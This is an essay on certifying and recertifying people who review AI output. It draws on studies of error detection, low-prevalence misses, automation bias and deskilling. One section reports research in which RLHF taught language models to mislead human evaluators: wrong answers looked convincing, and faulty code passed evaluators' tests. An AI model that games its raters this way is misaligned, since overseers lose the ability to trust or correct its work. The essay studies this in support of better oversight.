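# Ongoing certification of the people who review AI output

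## What reviewers of AI output do, and what certifying them involves

Reviewers of AI output judge whether what an AI system produces is correct, good or safe. Developers employ them to train and measure models, and organisations that use AI rely on them to approve its work before anyone acts on it. To certify a reviewer, a certifying body would test the person and formally state that he or she has a defined competence, for a specified kind of work and a specified period. To recertify the reviewer, it would gather fresh evidence of that competence. Several older professions already retest their members, but no established scheme appears to retest reviewers of AI output when the AI they review changes. Such a scheme is for now only a proposal.

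### Three kinds of reviewer

A preference rater helps train a model by comparing two of its answers to the same question, such as a parent's question about how much paracetamol to give a toddler, and picking the better one. Developers commonly use many such choices to fit a second model, called a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Suppose one of the two answers is warm and fluent but gives the dose for an older child, and the rater picks it. The training data then records the answer with the wrong dose as the better one. One such choice hardly matters, but if raters regularly miss that sort of error, training pushes the model towards fluent answers with wrong numbers, and every later user gets the resulting model.

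Expert reviewers' judgments are used to measure models. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of language models as judges of machine translation, used a pool of 35 professional translators, all native Russian speakers with advanced English. Three of them independently graded each segment of text, and each translator graded an average of 17 segments per pass. To measure how closely the experts agreed, the researchers treated two of the three gradings as the gold standard, scored the third against each of them, and averaged the results. Because the experts' gradings were themselves the answer key, this comparison could not reveal an error that all three experts shared. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents can reproduce published research on language models, had three specialists examine each of 40 sampled papers to check its unit tests, the small programs that decide whether a piece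 of code works. If the specialists miss a faulty test, every model that later takes the benchmark can get a wrong mark on that item.

A professional approver checks AI output at work, as when a software engineer reads AI-written code before it goes live. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. An AI tool analyses a CT scan of a patient's head, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. A radiologist reviews the images and highlights and decides what to do. If both the tool and the radiologist miss a haemorrhage, it goes undiagnosed. The work is often more mundane. In IT Brew's *What makes a good human in the loop?*, Travis Rehl of the cloud consultancy Innovative Solutions describes a tool that uses records of earlier projects to draft "scope" documents, which set out what a client will get. A member of the sales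 team who knows the job must review and approve each draft.

A reviewer's verdict therefore becomes a training signal, a published score or a release decision. An approver's mistake quickly reaches one patient or one product, and somebody may notice it. Mistakes by raters and graders are mixed into a large body of data, so nobody is likely to trace a later fault back to those mistakes.

### Where reviewers fit in the oversight of AI

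Gaube and colleagues wrote their paper because organisations and lawmakers often ask for "human oversight" without specifying it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires that natural persons oversee high-risk AI systems. The paper separates a task layer, where the AI system and its users do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene in it. It divides oversight into three kinds. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm, as the radiologist does. In systemic oversight, people look at many outputs together and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, they enforce legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to order that the developer retrain a model. These are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who overrides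 a wrong result and also reports the pattern to the developers carries out real-time oversight and informs systemic oversight. Professional approvers belong to real-time oversight. Raters and graders fit systemic oversight best, since developers use their pooled verdicts to change the system.

The same paper lists three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies inadequate output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, a person catches bad output and leaves good output alone well enough that human and AI together do better than either alone. A test of reviewers needs to cover both of these skills, because a radiologist who overrides correct results adds new errors.

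In this framework, successful monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. An examination can test a reviewer's ability to notice and interpret information. The availability of the information and the reviewer's time and authority to act depend on the employer and the software, so certifying a radiologist who has thirty seconds per scan does not give them more time.

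### What competence consists of

Subject knowledge is the most familiar component and the easiest to document. LMR-BENCH admitted graders who met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications in the field, two first-authored papers at leading venues within five years, or experience as a reviewer for those venues (comparable research standing also counted). People who meet such conditions know the field, but the conditions are much weaker evidence that the same people, who spent about ten minutes on each code evaluation, will notice when the code is wrong.

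Noticing errors is a separate skill from writing well or knowing the subject. Many good writers are poor proofreaders, and a physician who knows the right dose may still read past a wrong one. Beyond Prompts came nearer to testing this skill directly. Its candidates took a post-editing test, in which a translator corrects a draft translation. They had to analyse the context and check facts against the source, and then had an interview.

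A reviewer also needs to know how the particular AI system fails. A junior colleague who is unsure of a reference usually shows it, but a language model can present an invented reference as confidently as a real one, so a reviewer can't rely on signs of hesitation. Aron Lindberg, a professor of information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told IT Brew that a human in the loop has to understand the data, how the tool works with it, and where the tool is likely to misfire. Employers sometimes find this knowledge and subject knowledge in different people. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Knowledge of how a system fails probably goes out of date faster than the other components, because it applies to one system and often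 to one version of it.

Reviewers also need to be attentive while they work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) names four conditions for an effective overseer: power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Self-control is the condition closest to attention, and a knowledgeable reviewer can still lack it at the end of the week. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight often means long stretches of passive monitoring, which people do badly, and that productivity targets can reward reviewers for accepting AI output quickly.

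Certification can test subject knowledge, error-finding skill and knowledge of AI failures fairly directly. An examiner can ask questions about the subject and have candidates look for known errors in output from the system they will review. Attention is harder to test because candidates concentrate more when they know they are being examined. The result therefore shows their best performance rather than their usual performance, which is what an employer needs to know. A long session with few errors would be closer to ordinary work, but candidates would still know they were being examined.

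For this reason, some projects check attention during the work itself. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) recruited crowd workers to evaluate summaries and screened them with an English comprehension test that mirrored the real task. The researchers also hid questions with predetermined answers among the real ones, at a rate of 5–10%, and rejected any submission that failed them. These hidden questions checked whether workers were using the ability they had shown on the entry test, which a certification scheme that relied on an examination alone would not measure.

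### Certification, recertification and accreditation

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, *Conformity assessment* (International Organization for Standardization, 2026), defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results" and qualification as "demonstrated education, training or work experience". By these definitions, LMR-BENCH selected its graders by qualification, while the translators' post-editing test examined competence. In a certificate, the certification body attests that a person has fulfilled the scheme's requirements. The certificate's scope names the specific jobs, roles or functions that the person can perform competently. An examiner could test a scope such as "checks AI-drafted reports of head CT scans for missed haemorrhage", whereas "good at checking AI" is too vague to test.

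Recertification renews the certificate. The final draft of the same standard, ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), describes it as a process "to confirm continued competence" and defines a certified person as someone who has fulfilled, and continues to fulfil, the requirements. The draft also provides for surveillance, the periodic monitoring of a certified person's performance while the certificate is valid. Hidden checks on a reviewer's daily work could serve as this monitoring.

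Accreditation applies to the body that issues the certificates. ISO describes it as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body operates according to international standards. *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification*, from the American National Standards Institute, quotes a definition under which the accreditor also vouches for the body's competence, impartiality and consistent operation. If a body certifies a radiologist as a reviewer of AI reports, the accreditor examines the body, including how it tests candidates and decides whom to certify, but does not test the radiologist.

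A course certificate is more familiar than certification and resembles it. It shows that someone took a course and, in the better programmes, passed a test at the end. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Assessment-based Certificate Programs* describes these better programmes as training with an end-of-course assessment. Certification measures people against predetermined standards. It leads to a time-limited credential that the holder has to maintain, according to the institute's *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010).

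A hiring test decides whether a person may start a particular job. *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models handle value dilemmas in daily life, used a demanding hiring test and loosely called it a "Certification Assessment". Its annotators needed a master's degree and at least 85 out of 100 on a closed-book theory test. After training, each annotator took the assessment by labelling 50 samples alone, and had to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75 against expert labels to pass. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two sets of labels, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, chance gives 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to 87.5% agreement.

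That is a serious entry test, but it admitted people to only one project, which trained, tested and used its own annotators. ISO's final draft treats training and certification by the same organisation as a threat to impartiality, which the certification body must identify and then eliminate or minimise. This threat would be especially serious for an AI company that certified its own raters, because it would need them to pass for its training run to go ahead.

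### Measuring how well a reviewer finds errors

Suppose a test contains 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones in random order. A reviewer flags 80 of the faulty items and 5 of the sound ones. The hit rate, the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, is 0.80. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, is 0.05.

Neither rate is informative alone. Someone who flags all 200 items has a perfect hit rate and has told the examiner nothing. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues also use to describe the monitoring of AI, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

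d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

For a given share, the function z gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, that has that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. For the reviewer in the example, z(0.80) is about 0.842 and z(0.05) is about −1.645, so d′ is 0.842 + 1.645, or about 2.49.

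The formula assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of sound items form a bell curve low on the scale, and impressions of faulty items form a second curve of the same width higher up. The curves overlap because some sound items look odd and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the middles of the two curves, in standard deviations. The decision threshold is the level of suspicion above which the reviewer flags an item. In the example, it lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle of the sound items and 0.842 below the middle of the faulty ones, and these distances add up to d′.

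A reviewer can move the threshold without becoming any better at telling faulty items from sound ones:

| Reviewer | Faulty items flagged (of 100) | Sound items flagged (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about flagging | 80 | 5 | 2.49 |
| Quick to flag | 95 | 20 | 2.49 |
| Flags almost everything | 99 | 99 | 0 |

The cautious reviewer and the quick one have the same sensitivity, and each judges 175 of the 200 items correctly. Which one an employer should prefer depends on which mistakes do more harm. A hospital worried about missing a haemorrhage may want the quick one, and a software team that gets too many false warnings may want the cautious one. The last row approximates a reviewer who flags everything, because z has no finite value at exactly 100%. Whenever the two rates are equal, d′ is zero and the reviewer's flags carry no information about which items are faulty.

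The example splits faulty and sound items evenly for simplicity, but real queues usually contain far fewer errors. A score from 200 items is only an estimate, and the d′ a reviewer needs depends on the job.

### A dated certificate and a moving target

Suppose the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 earned that score in January, on reports from a model that tended to invent references. In June the developer replaces it with a model that cites real papers but occasionally misstates their findings. The reviewer could catch the old fault by looking up the reference, but has to read the paper to catch the new one. The January score is therefore weak evidence of how well the reviewer will check the new model's reports. Nobody could tell this from the certificate's scope, because "checks AI-drafted literature reports" describes the job equally well before and after the change.

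Using AI may also undermine the expertise people need to oversee it, because they hand over more of the thinking and get less practice and feedback. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma. Errors may become rarer and harder to see while the reviewer's skill declines, and the certificate would show neither change. Recertification is the standard remedy, but certification bodies usually schedule it at set intervals, and a developer can replace a model at any time in between.

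## Why errors become harder to find as AI output improves

A reviewer whose skill stays the same while the AI improves will probably catch a smaller share of its errors over time, because faulty items become rarer, the remaining faults are less obvious, and there is more output to check. The reviewer's skill may also decline through lack of practice.

### People miss rare targets

Psychologists study the effect of rarity with visual search tasks, in which a person looks at a series of images and decides whether each contains a target. Wolfe and colleagues ran an early experiment that simulated baggage screening. According to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In screening tasks the image stays in view until the searcher moves on, as *Use-inspired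 basic research in medical image perception* points out, so the misses aren't caused by targets disappearing too soon.

Professional searches often involve even rarer targets. The same review reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in North America. Training doesn't remove the problem. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence that rarity also affects trained radiologists and transport security officers, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and difficult to mitigate.

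Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. The older explanation is that people who rarely see a target demand more evidence before reporting one. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* mentions both this higher threshold and the possibility that people stop searching sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* instead proposes that people mentally disengage when there is rarely anything to find. The cause matters for certification because a reviewer with a high threshold can still tell good items from bad and may only need a reason to flag more. A reviewer whose mind has wandered has temporarily lost some of that ability, so telling them to flag more would mostly produce false alarms.

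### A reviewer with a d′ of 2

The threshold account has a surprising consequence, which is clearest in a calculation. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. On the scale of suspicion, the curve for sound items is centered at 0 and the curve for faulty items at 2. The reviewer flags every item above a threshold t. The error prevalence, p, is the share of items in the queue that contain an error.

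If the reviewer raises t by a tiny amount, he or she avoids a few false alarms and misses a few more errors. The number of false alarms avoided is proportional to (1 − p) × φ(t), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The number of extra misses is proportional to p × φ(t − 2). Raising the threshold reduces total mistakes as long as the false alarms avoided outnumber the extra misses, so the best threshold is the point where the two are equal:

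(1 − p) × φ(t) = p × φ(t − 2)

The height φ(x) is proportional to e^(−x²/2), so φ(t − 2) divided by φ(t) is e^(2t − 2). Setting this ratio equal to (1 − p)/p and taking logarithms gives:

t = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − p)/p)

When half the items are faulty, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1, midway between the two curves. When 10% are faulty, ln(9) is about 2.20 and the threshold rises to 2.10. This is slightly above the middle of the faulty curve, so the reviewer misses slightly more than half the errors. When 1% are faulty, ln(99) is about 4.60 and the threshold is 3.30. Few faulty items and almost no sound ones look suspicious enough to exceed it.

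| Items with an error | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 79 of 500 | 79 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 54 of 100 | 16 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9 of 10 | 0.5 |

The reviewer's sensitivity is 2 in every row. At 1% prevalence, for example, z(hit rate) is −1.30 and z(false-alarm rate) is −3.30, a difference of 2. Only the threshold changes between rows. The reviewer is as careful and able as before, and is using the threshold that produces the fewest total mistakes.

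Minimizing total mistakes is a poor standard for most review work. At 1% prevalence, a reviewer who follows it makes about 9.5 mistakes per 1,000 items, and someone who approved everything unread would make 10, so an employer who pays for the review gets almost nothing for the money. If a missed error did 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best threshold at 1% prevalence would return to 1 and the hit rate to 84%. The reviewer would then raise about 157 false alarms per 1,000 items, and somebody would have to look into each one.

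The number of missed errors still falls with each row of the table, from 79 to 54 to 9 per 1,000 items, because the AI makes fewer errors. People who use the output are better off, but the reviewer contributes less, which matters most where the few remaining errors are serious. By the same calculation, a reviewer who catches 84% of the errors in an examination where half the items are faulty may catch 10% at work, so the examination result can mislead an employer.

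Real people don't adjust as far as this ideal reviewer. In the baggage experiment, the hit rate fell much less, from 93% to 70%. The targets were probably easier to tell apart from the clutter, and people rarely know the exact prevalence or respond to it perfectly. If a model update suddenly made errors more common, a reviewer used to the old version might still expect few errors and keep a threshold that was now too high.

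### Direct tests with AI

The same pattern appears among people who label data for AI systems. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), annotators missed more targets when targets were rare and raised more false alarms when they were common. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced both kinds of mistake. But in one experiment, when only 10% of items were targets, individual annotators missed more than half of them, and adding more judgments did not lower the miss rate. This is because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the annotators make. If each of three annotators independently misses 60% of the faulty items, a majority vote misses about 65%. Developers who pool raters' verdicts therefore can't assume that adding raters will make up for a shared threshold for flagging items.

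But labelling differs from reviewing because the annotator doesn't start from an AI's answer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to review. They showed people images of ten letters and asked whether a perfect T appeared among the L-like shapes. A simulated AI drew a box around the letter it identified as a T. Because the researchers invented the AI's answers, they could set its accuracy exactly. They divided 208 people among six accuracy levels, from 50% to 95%.

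People's overall accuracy rose with the AI's, but the results were less encouraging when the AI was wrong. When it put a box around an L in an image without a T, people could notice the error just by looking inside the box. Nearly everyone noticed when the AI was often wrong, but people with the 95% accurate AI noticed significantly less often than people with the 50% accurate one. When the AI overlooked a T, people found it less than 70% of the time at every accuracy level, whereas people in a separate experiment without AI found about 74% of the targets.

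This is the most direct evidence that better AI makes its errors easier to overlook, but it is fairly limited. Each person in the 95% group saw only two images with a wrongly placed box and no T. In a larger follow-up with 587 people and accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, Matzen and colleagues found no significant effect of the AI's accuracy on how often people noticed its errors, although the average detection rates for wrongly placed boxes and overlooked targets did drift downwards as accuracy rose. Either chance or an effect that appears mainly at very high accuracy could explain both results.

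People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy made a clearer difference. Among those who worked with the 50% accurate version, people who overestimated its accuracy gave the right answer on 67% of the trials where it was wrong, compared with 85% for those who estimated it correctly. It is unclear whether overestimating the AI's accuracy caused people to miss errors, because someone who fails to notice errors will naturally think there are fewer of them.

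### Familiar warning signs stop working

Reviewers rely on shortcuts, most of which work for only one kind of error. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) gives an example from academic peer review. Reviewers treated clear prose as evidence of clear thinking, which did little harm when a polished manuscript took months of effort. Now anyone can generate competent academic prose on demand, so the quality of the writing no longer separates good work from bad, and Kostakos argues that reviewers should mostly ignore it. He doesn't test this experimentally, but there is some evidence that polished papers get past reviewers with faults that a simple search would expose. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two leading computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented.

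In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several anonymised language models over three rounds. The errors shifted from plain factual mistakes towards distortions of meaning hidden behind fluent prose, orderly structure and plausible citations. Evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and they relied more on how an answer looked as the tasks became denser. The researchers deliberately changed the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, so the shift can't be attributed to better models, but the results suggest that evaluators favour fluent answers most when checking is hardest.

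Programmers use a different shortcut. They run the tests and accept the code if it passes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well this works when an AI agent writes the code. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it passed the checks but broke a stated requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

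Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39%. They seldom realised they had missed one. In 34 of the 43 tasks where a defect survived, the participant rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

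Programming knowledge helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A certifying body that accepted "two years' experience with AI coding tools" as evidence of competence would therefore be using a criterion that did not predict success in this study. A test of ordinary Python would have been more informative.

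People seemed to check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Overall, participants also fixed about the same share of silent defects before the visible failure as after it. If the short-lived effect is real, better AI also makes silent defects harder to catch because people have fewer visible failures to remind them to check.

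### Whether training and warnings help

Feedback may have helped participants in the same experiment fix more defects. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how well their solutions had done. Participants then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. Every participant received the feedback, so practice with the interface may account for part of the gain. Participants' confidence stayed high whether or not they had found the defect, which suggests that they learned to check better without learning to judge when they had checked enough.

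A plain warning has a smaller and less certain effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. At the end, 93% of those who had been warned reported noticing errors, compared with 82% of those who had not. This measures whether people noticed any errors, which is much easier than finding a particular one. Both groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI had erred.

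Better tools can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three studies of people who checked the step-by-step record of an AI agent's work. With the usual long record, people missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

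*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends more specific training on what kinds of errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, and how to weigh claims against outside evidence. This is sensible advice, though knowledge of a model's typical errors may become outdated when the model is replaced. The habit of checking claims against their sources should remain useful, because it doesn't depend on a claim looking suspicious.

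### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

Improvements in AI have removed the signs that warn reviewers of errors, but training can also remove them without making the AI any better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on raters' verdicts. Raters approve some wrong answers, so the model can earn a higher reward by producing more answers like these.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training, with no instruction to deceive anyone. The researchers used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to solve programming problems. People judged each model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which version had produced it. The 35 evaluators who judged reading answers had three minutes per question. The ten who judged programs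 were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per problem and could write and run their own tests. The researchers already knew the correct answers, paid evaluators more for correct verdicts, and never showed anyone the same question twice.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences and once with one built from verdicts on the reading task itself. In all three cases, people approved the model's output more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while its correctness hardly changed. They call a wrong answer that a person accepts a "false positive", which in error-finding is called a miss.

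| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | All verdicts wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

The researchers ruled out reduced effort as the explanation. Evaluators of the reading task used their full three minutes for both versions, and evaluators of the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests for it. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

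The programming results show how training can defeat a particular method of checking. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model in training for programs that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. Before training, a faulty program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. After training, many faulty programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators depended even more on the tests that no longer worked. Evaluators often began by looking for code likely to fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer of those mistakes too.

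On these averages, an evaluator who caught 70% of the faulty programs before the model was trained would catch 52% afterwards, so a certificate could become outdated after a single training run. The problem may get worse if certified raters supply the training signal, because training then favors the errors those raters tend to miss. Raters who all learned the same checking routine might miss more of the same errors than raters who learned different ones, although Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

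The experiment is two years old, and its numbers shouldn't be applied to current models. The models had about seven billion parameters, the time limits were tight, and the programming reward was deliberately crude. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the resulting model was more often right and misled people far less often when it was wrong. A developer with a reliable way to check answers can therefore avoid much of the problem, but developers use human raters mainly where no such check exists.

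### More to review and less reason to look

A reviewer who needs twenty minutes to find an error may have only five. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them) was 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of reviewers was only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

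Automated reviewers took up much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment. A reviewer may read the code carefully and still leave no comment, but one with twice the load has less time to read carefully.

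The share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if thinner review had let through many more defects. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that their measures miss slower kinds of damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may have caught the defects that people no longer did, or human reviewers may never have caught many serious defects.

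Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid. Naito also models a workload that grows by a fixed percentage each year while the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount. Eventually the workload always exceeds what the reviewers can handle. If the workload grows 30% a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays that point by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and it applies to places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and journals. A hospital has a better chance of keeping up with its scans, because their number depends on how many patients it has.

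Better AI also weakens the usual incentive for reviewers to be careful. Bastani and Cachon (2025) call this the human–AI contracting paradox, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) restates and extends it. Suppose an employer pays a reviewer according to how many items end up correct. When the AI is nearly always right, careful reviewing hardly changes that number, so it has little effect on the reviewer's pay.

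As a simplified example, suppose careful checking takes effort worth $1 per item to the reviewer and finds 80% of the errors, while approving items unread takes no effort and finds none. The employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out right. If the error rate is p, checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by 0.8 × p, so the bonus must be at least $1 divided by 0.8 × p to make checking worthwhile. That is $12.50 per item at an error rate of 10%, $125 at 1%, and $1,250 at 0.1%. The employer would pay the $1,250 bonus on nearly every item, because nearly every item is right at that error rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves more generally that when pay depends only on the observed accuracy of the results, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's accuracy approaches 100%.

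That condition matters because an employer can pay on a different basis, for instance by planting known errors in the queue and rewarding reviewers for catching them, however rarely the AI itself errs. Laboratory studies also suggest that motivation helps people find rare targets. Rewards weakened the effect of rarity in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, and so did intrinsic motivation in the study that reported the baggage-screening figures. Professional pride or fear of harming a patient may keep some reviewers attentive at pay too low to motivate the purely self-interested reviewer in the model.

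### Experts who rejected AI work

In some recent studies, experts had little trouble recognising poor AI output. For each of two unpublished research papers, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the paper's central question, six days and $3,000 of model use. The agent did all the engineering without human help and wrote up its results. The original researchers graded its papers as conference submissions and confidently rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. A repeat of one project with a different model and software produced similar failures.

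The graders had advantages that conference reviewers mostly lack. They had spent months on the same question, were prepared to spend days on the review, and knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier project that submitted three AI-written papers to a workshop for blind review, where one scored above the threshold for acceptance. They also cite an experiment in which two committees at a leading conference judged the same submissions and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so one acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good.

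In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the company Sovrano AI had business experts rank answers to questions about executive decisions without knowing who or what had written them. For 33 questions, one of the answers came from a human expert, and the experts ranked that answer first 74% of the time. They evidently looked past fluent prose, and they had time to do so, since evaluating six model answers to one question took about five hours.

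The comparison favoured the human answers in other ways. The question writers had reworked each question, about 30 times on average, until a language model's answers covered no more than 60% of the points on a checklist. The same people wrote both the checklists and the human answers, so the human answers unsurprisingly covered nearly every point. The experts also agreed only moderately on how to rank the models. Even so, the blind rankings are good evidence that specialists with enough time can still prefer substance to polish.

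The AI research papers had flaws throughout, including small or hand-made datasets and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence. AI reviewers that the agent consulted pointed out many of the same problems and never recommended acceptance. Rejecting such a paper takes expertise, but the grader can find a reason on almost any page. Success at this is weak evidence that a reviewer can find one wrong dose among a thousand correct ones.

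## How routine reliance on AI weakens unaided skill

A reviewer's ability may fall as errors become rarer and better hidden, because the AI that makes errors rarer also takes over the work that taught people to recognise them. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes over the ordinary work and leaves people the abnormal cases it can't handle. Those cases are the hardest, and people are out of practice when they get them because they no longer do the ordinary work that prepared them.

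Programmers who write code every day learn to recognize date-handling errors mostly by making them. If one AI writes the code and another checks it, programmers seldom see such errors, but they still have to judge the occasional change that both systems get wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up Bainbridge's argument as it applies to people who supervise AI agents.

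### Four problems that look alike

A reviewer who misses an error after months of working with AI may have any of four problems. Only the first is deskilling, though writers on the subject often use the word for all four.

| Problem | What has happened | What the reviewer does without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | The reviewer could once find this kind of error and no longer can | Misses errors that he or she used to find |
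| Skill never acquired | The reviewer learned the job with AI and never learned to find the error alone | Misses the errors, with no better past record |
| Lost awareness of the situation | The reviewer has the skill but hasn't followed this piece of work | Struggles at first and improves after catching up |
| Automation bias | The reviewer has the skill but follows the AI's answer, or its silence | Finds the error |

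The remedies differ too. Practice should help reviewers who have lost a skill, and teaching should help those who never acquired it. Reviewers who have lost track of an agent's work need time to read back through it. Automation bias is harder to correct. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a review which found that experts are also prone to it and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

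An unaided examination can reveal the first two problems but could miss automation bias entirely, because it removes the AI that causes the bias. An examination with the AI switched on can miss a reviewer's loss of skill, because a good tool can make up for it. A certifying body that wants to detect both lost skill and automation bias would have to test reviewers with and without the AI.

### The colonoscopy study

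The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after a period of using it. That study is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's colon and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

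Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the tool switched on automatically on some dates and off on others. This let the researchers study unaided procedures by doctors who used AI on other days. They compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

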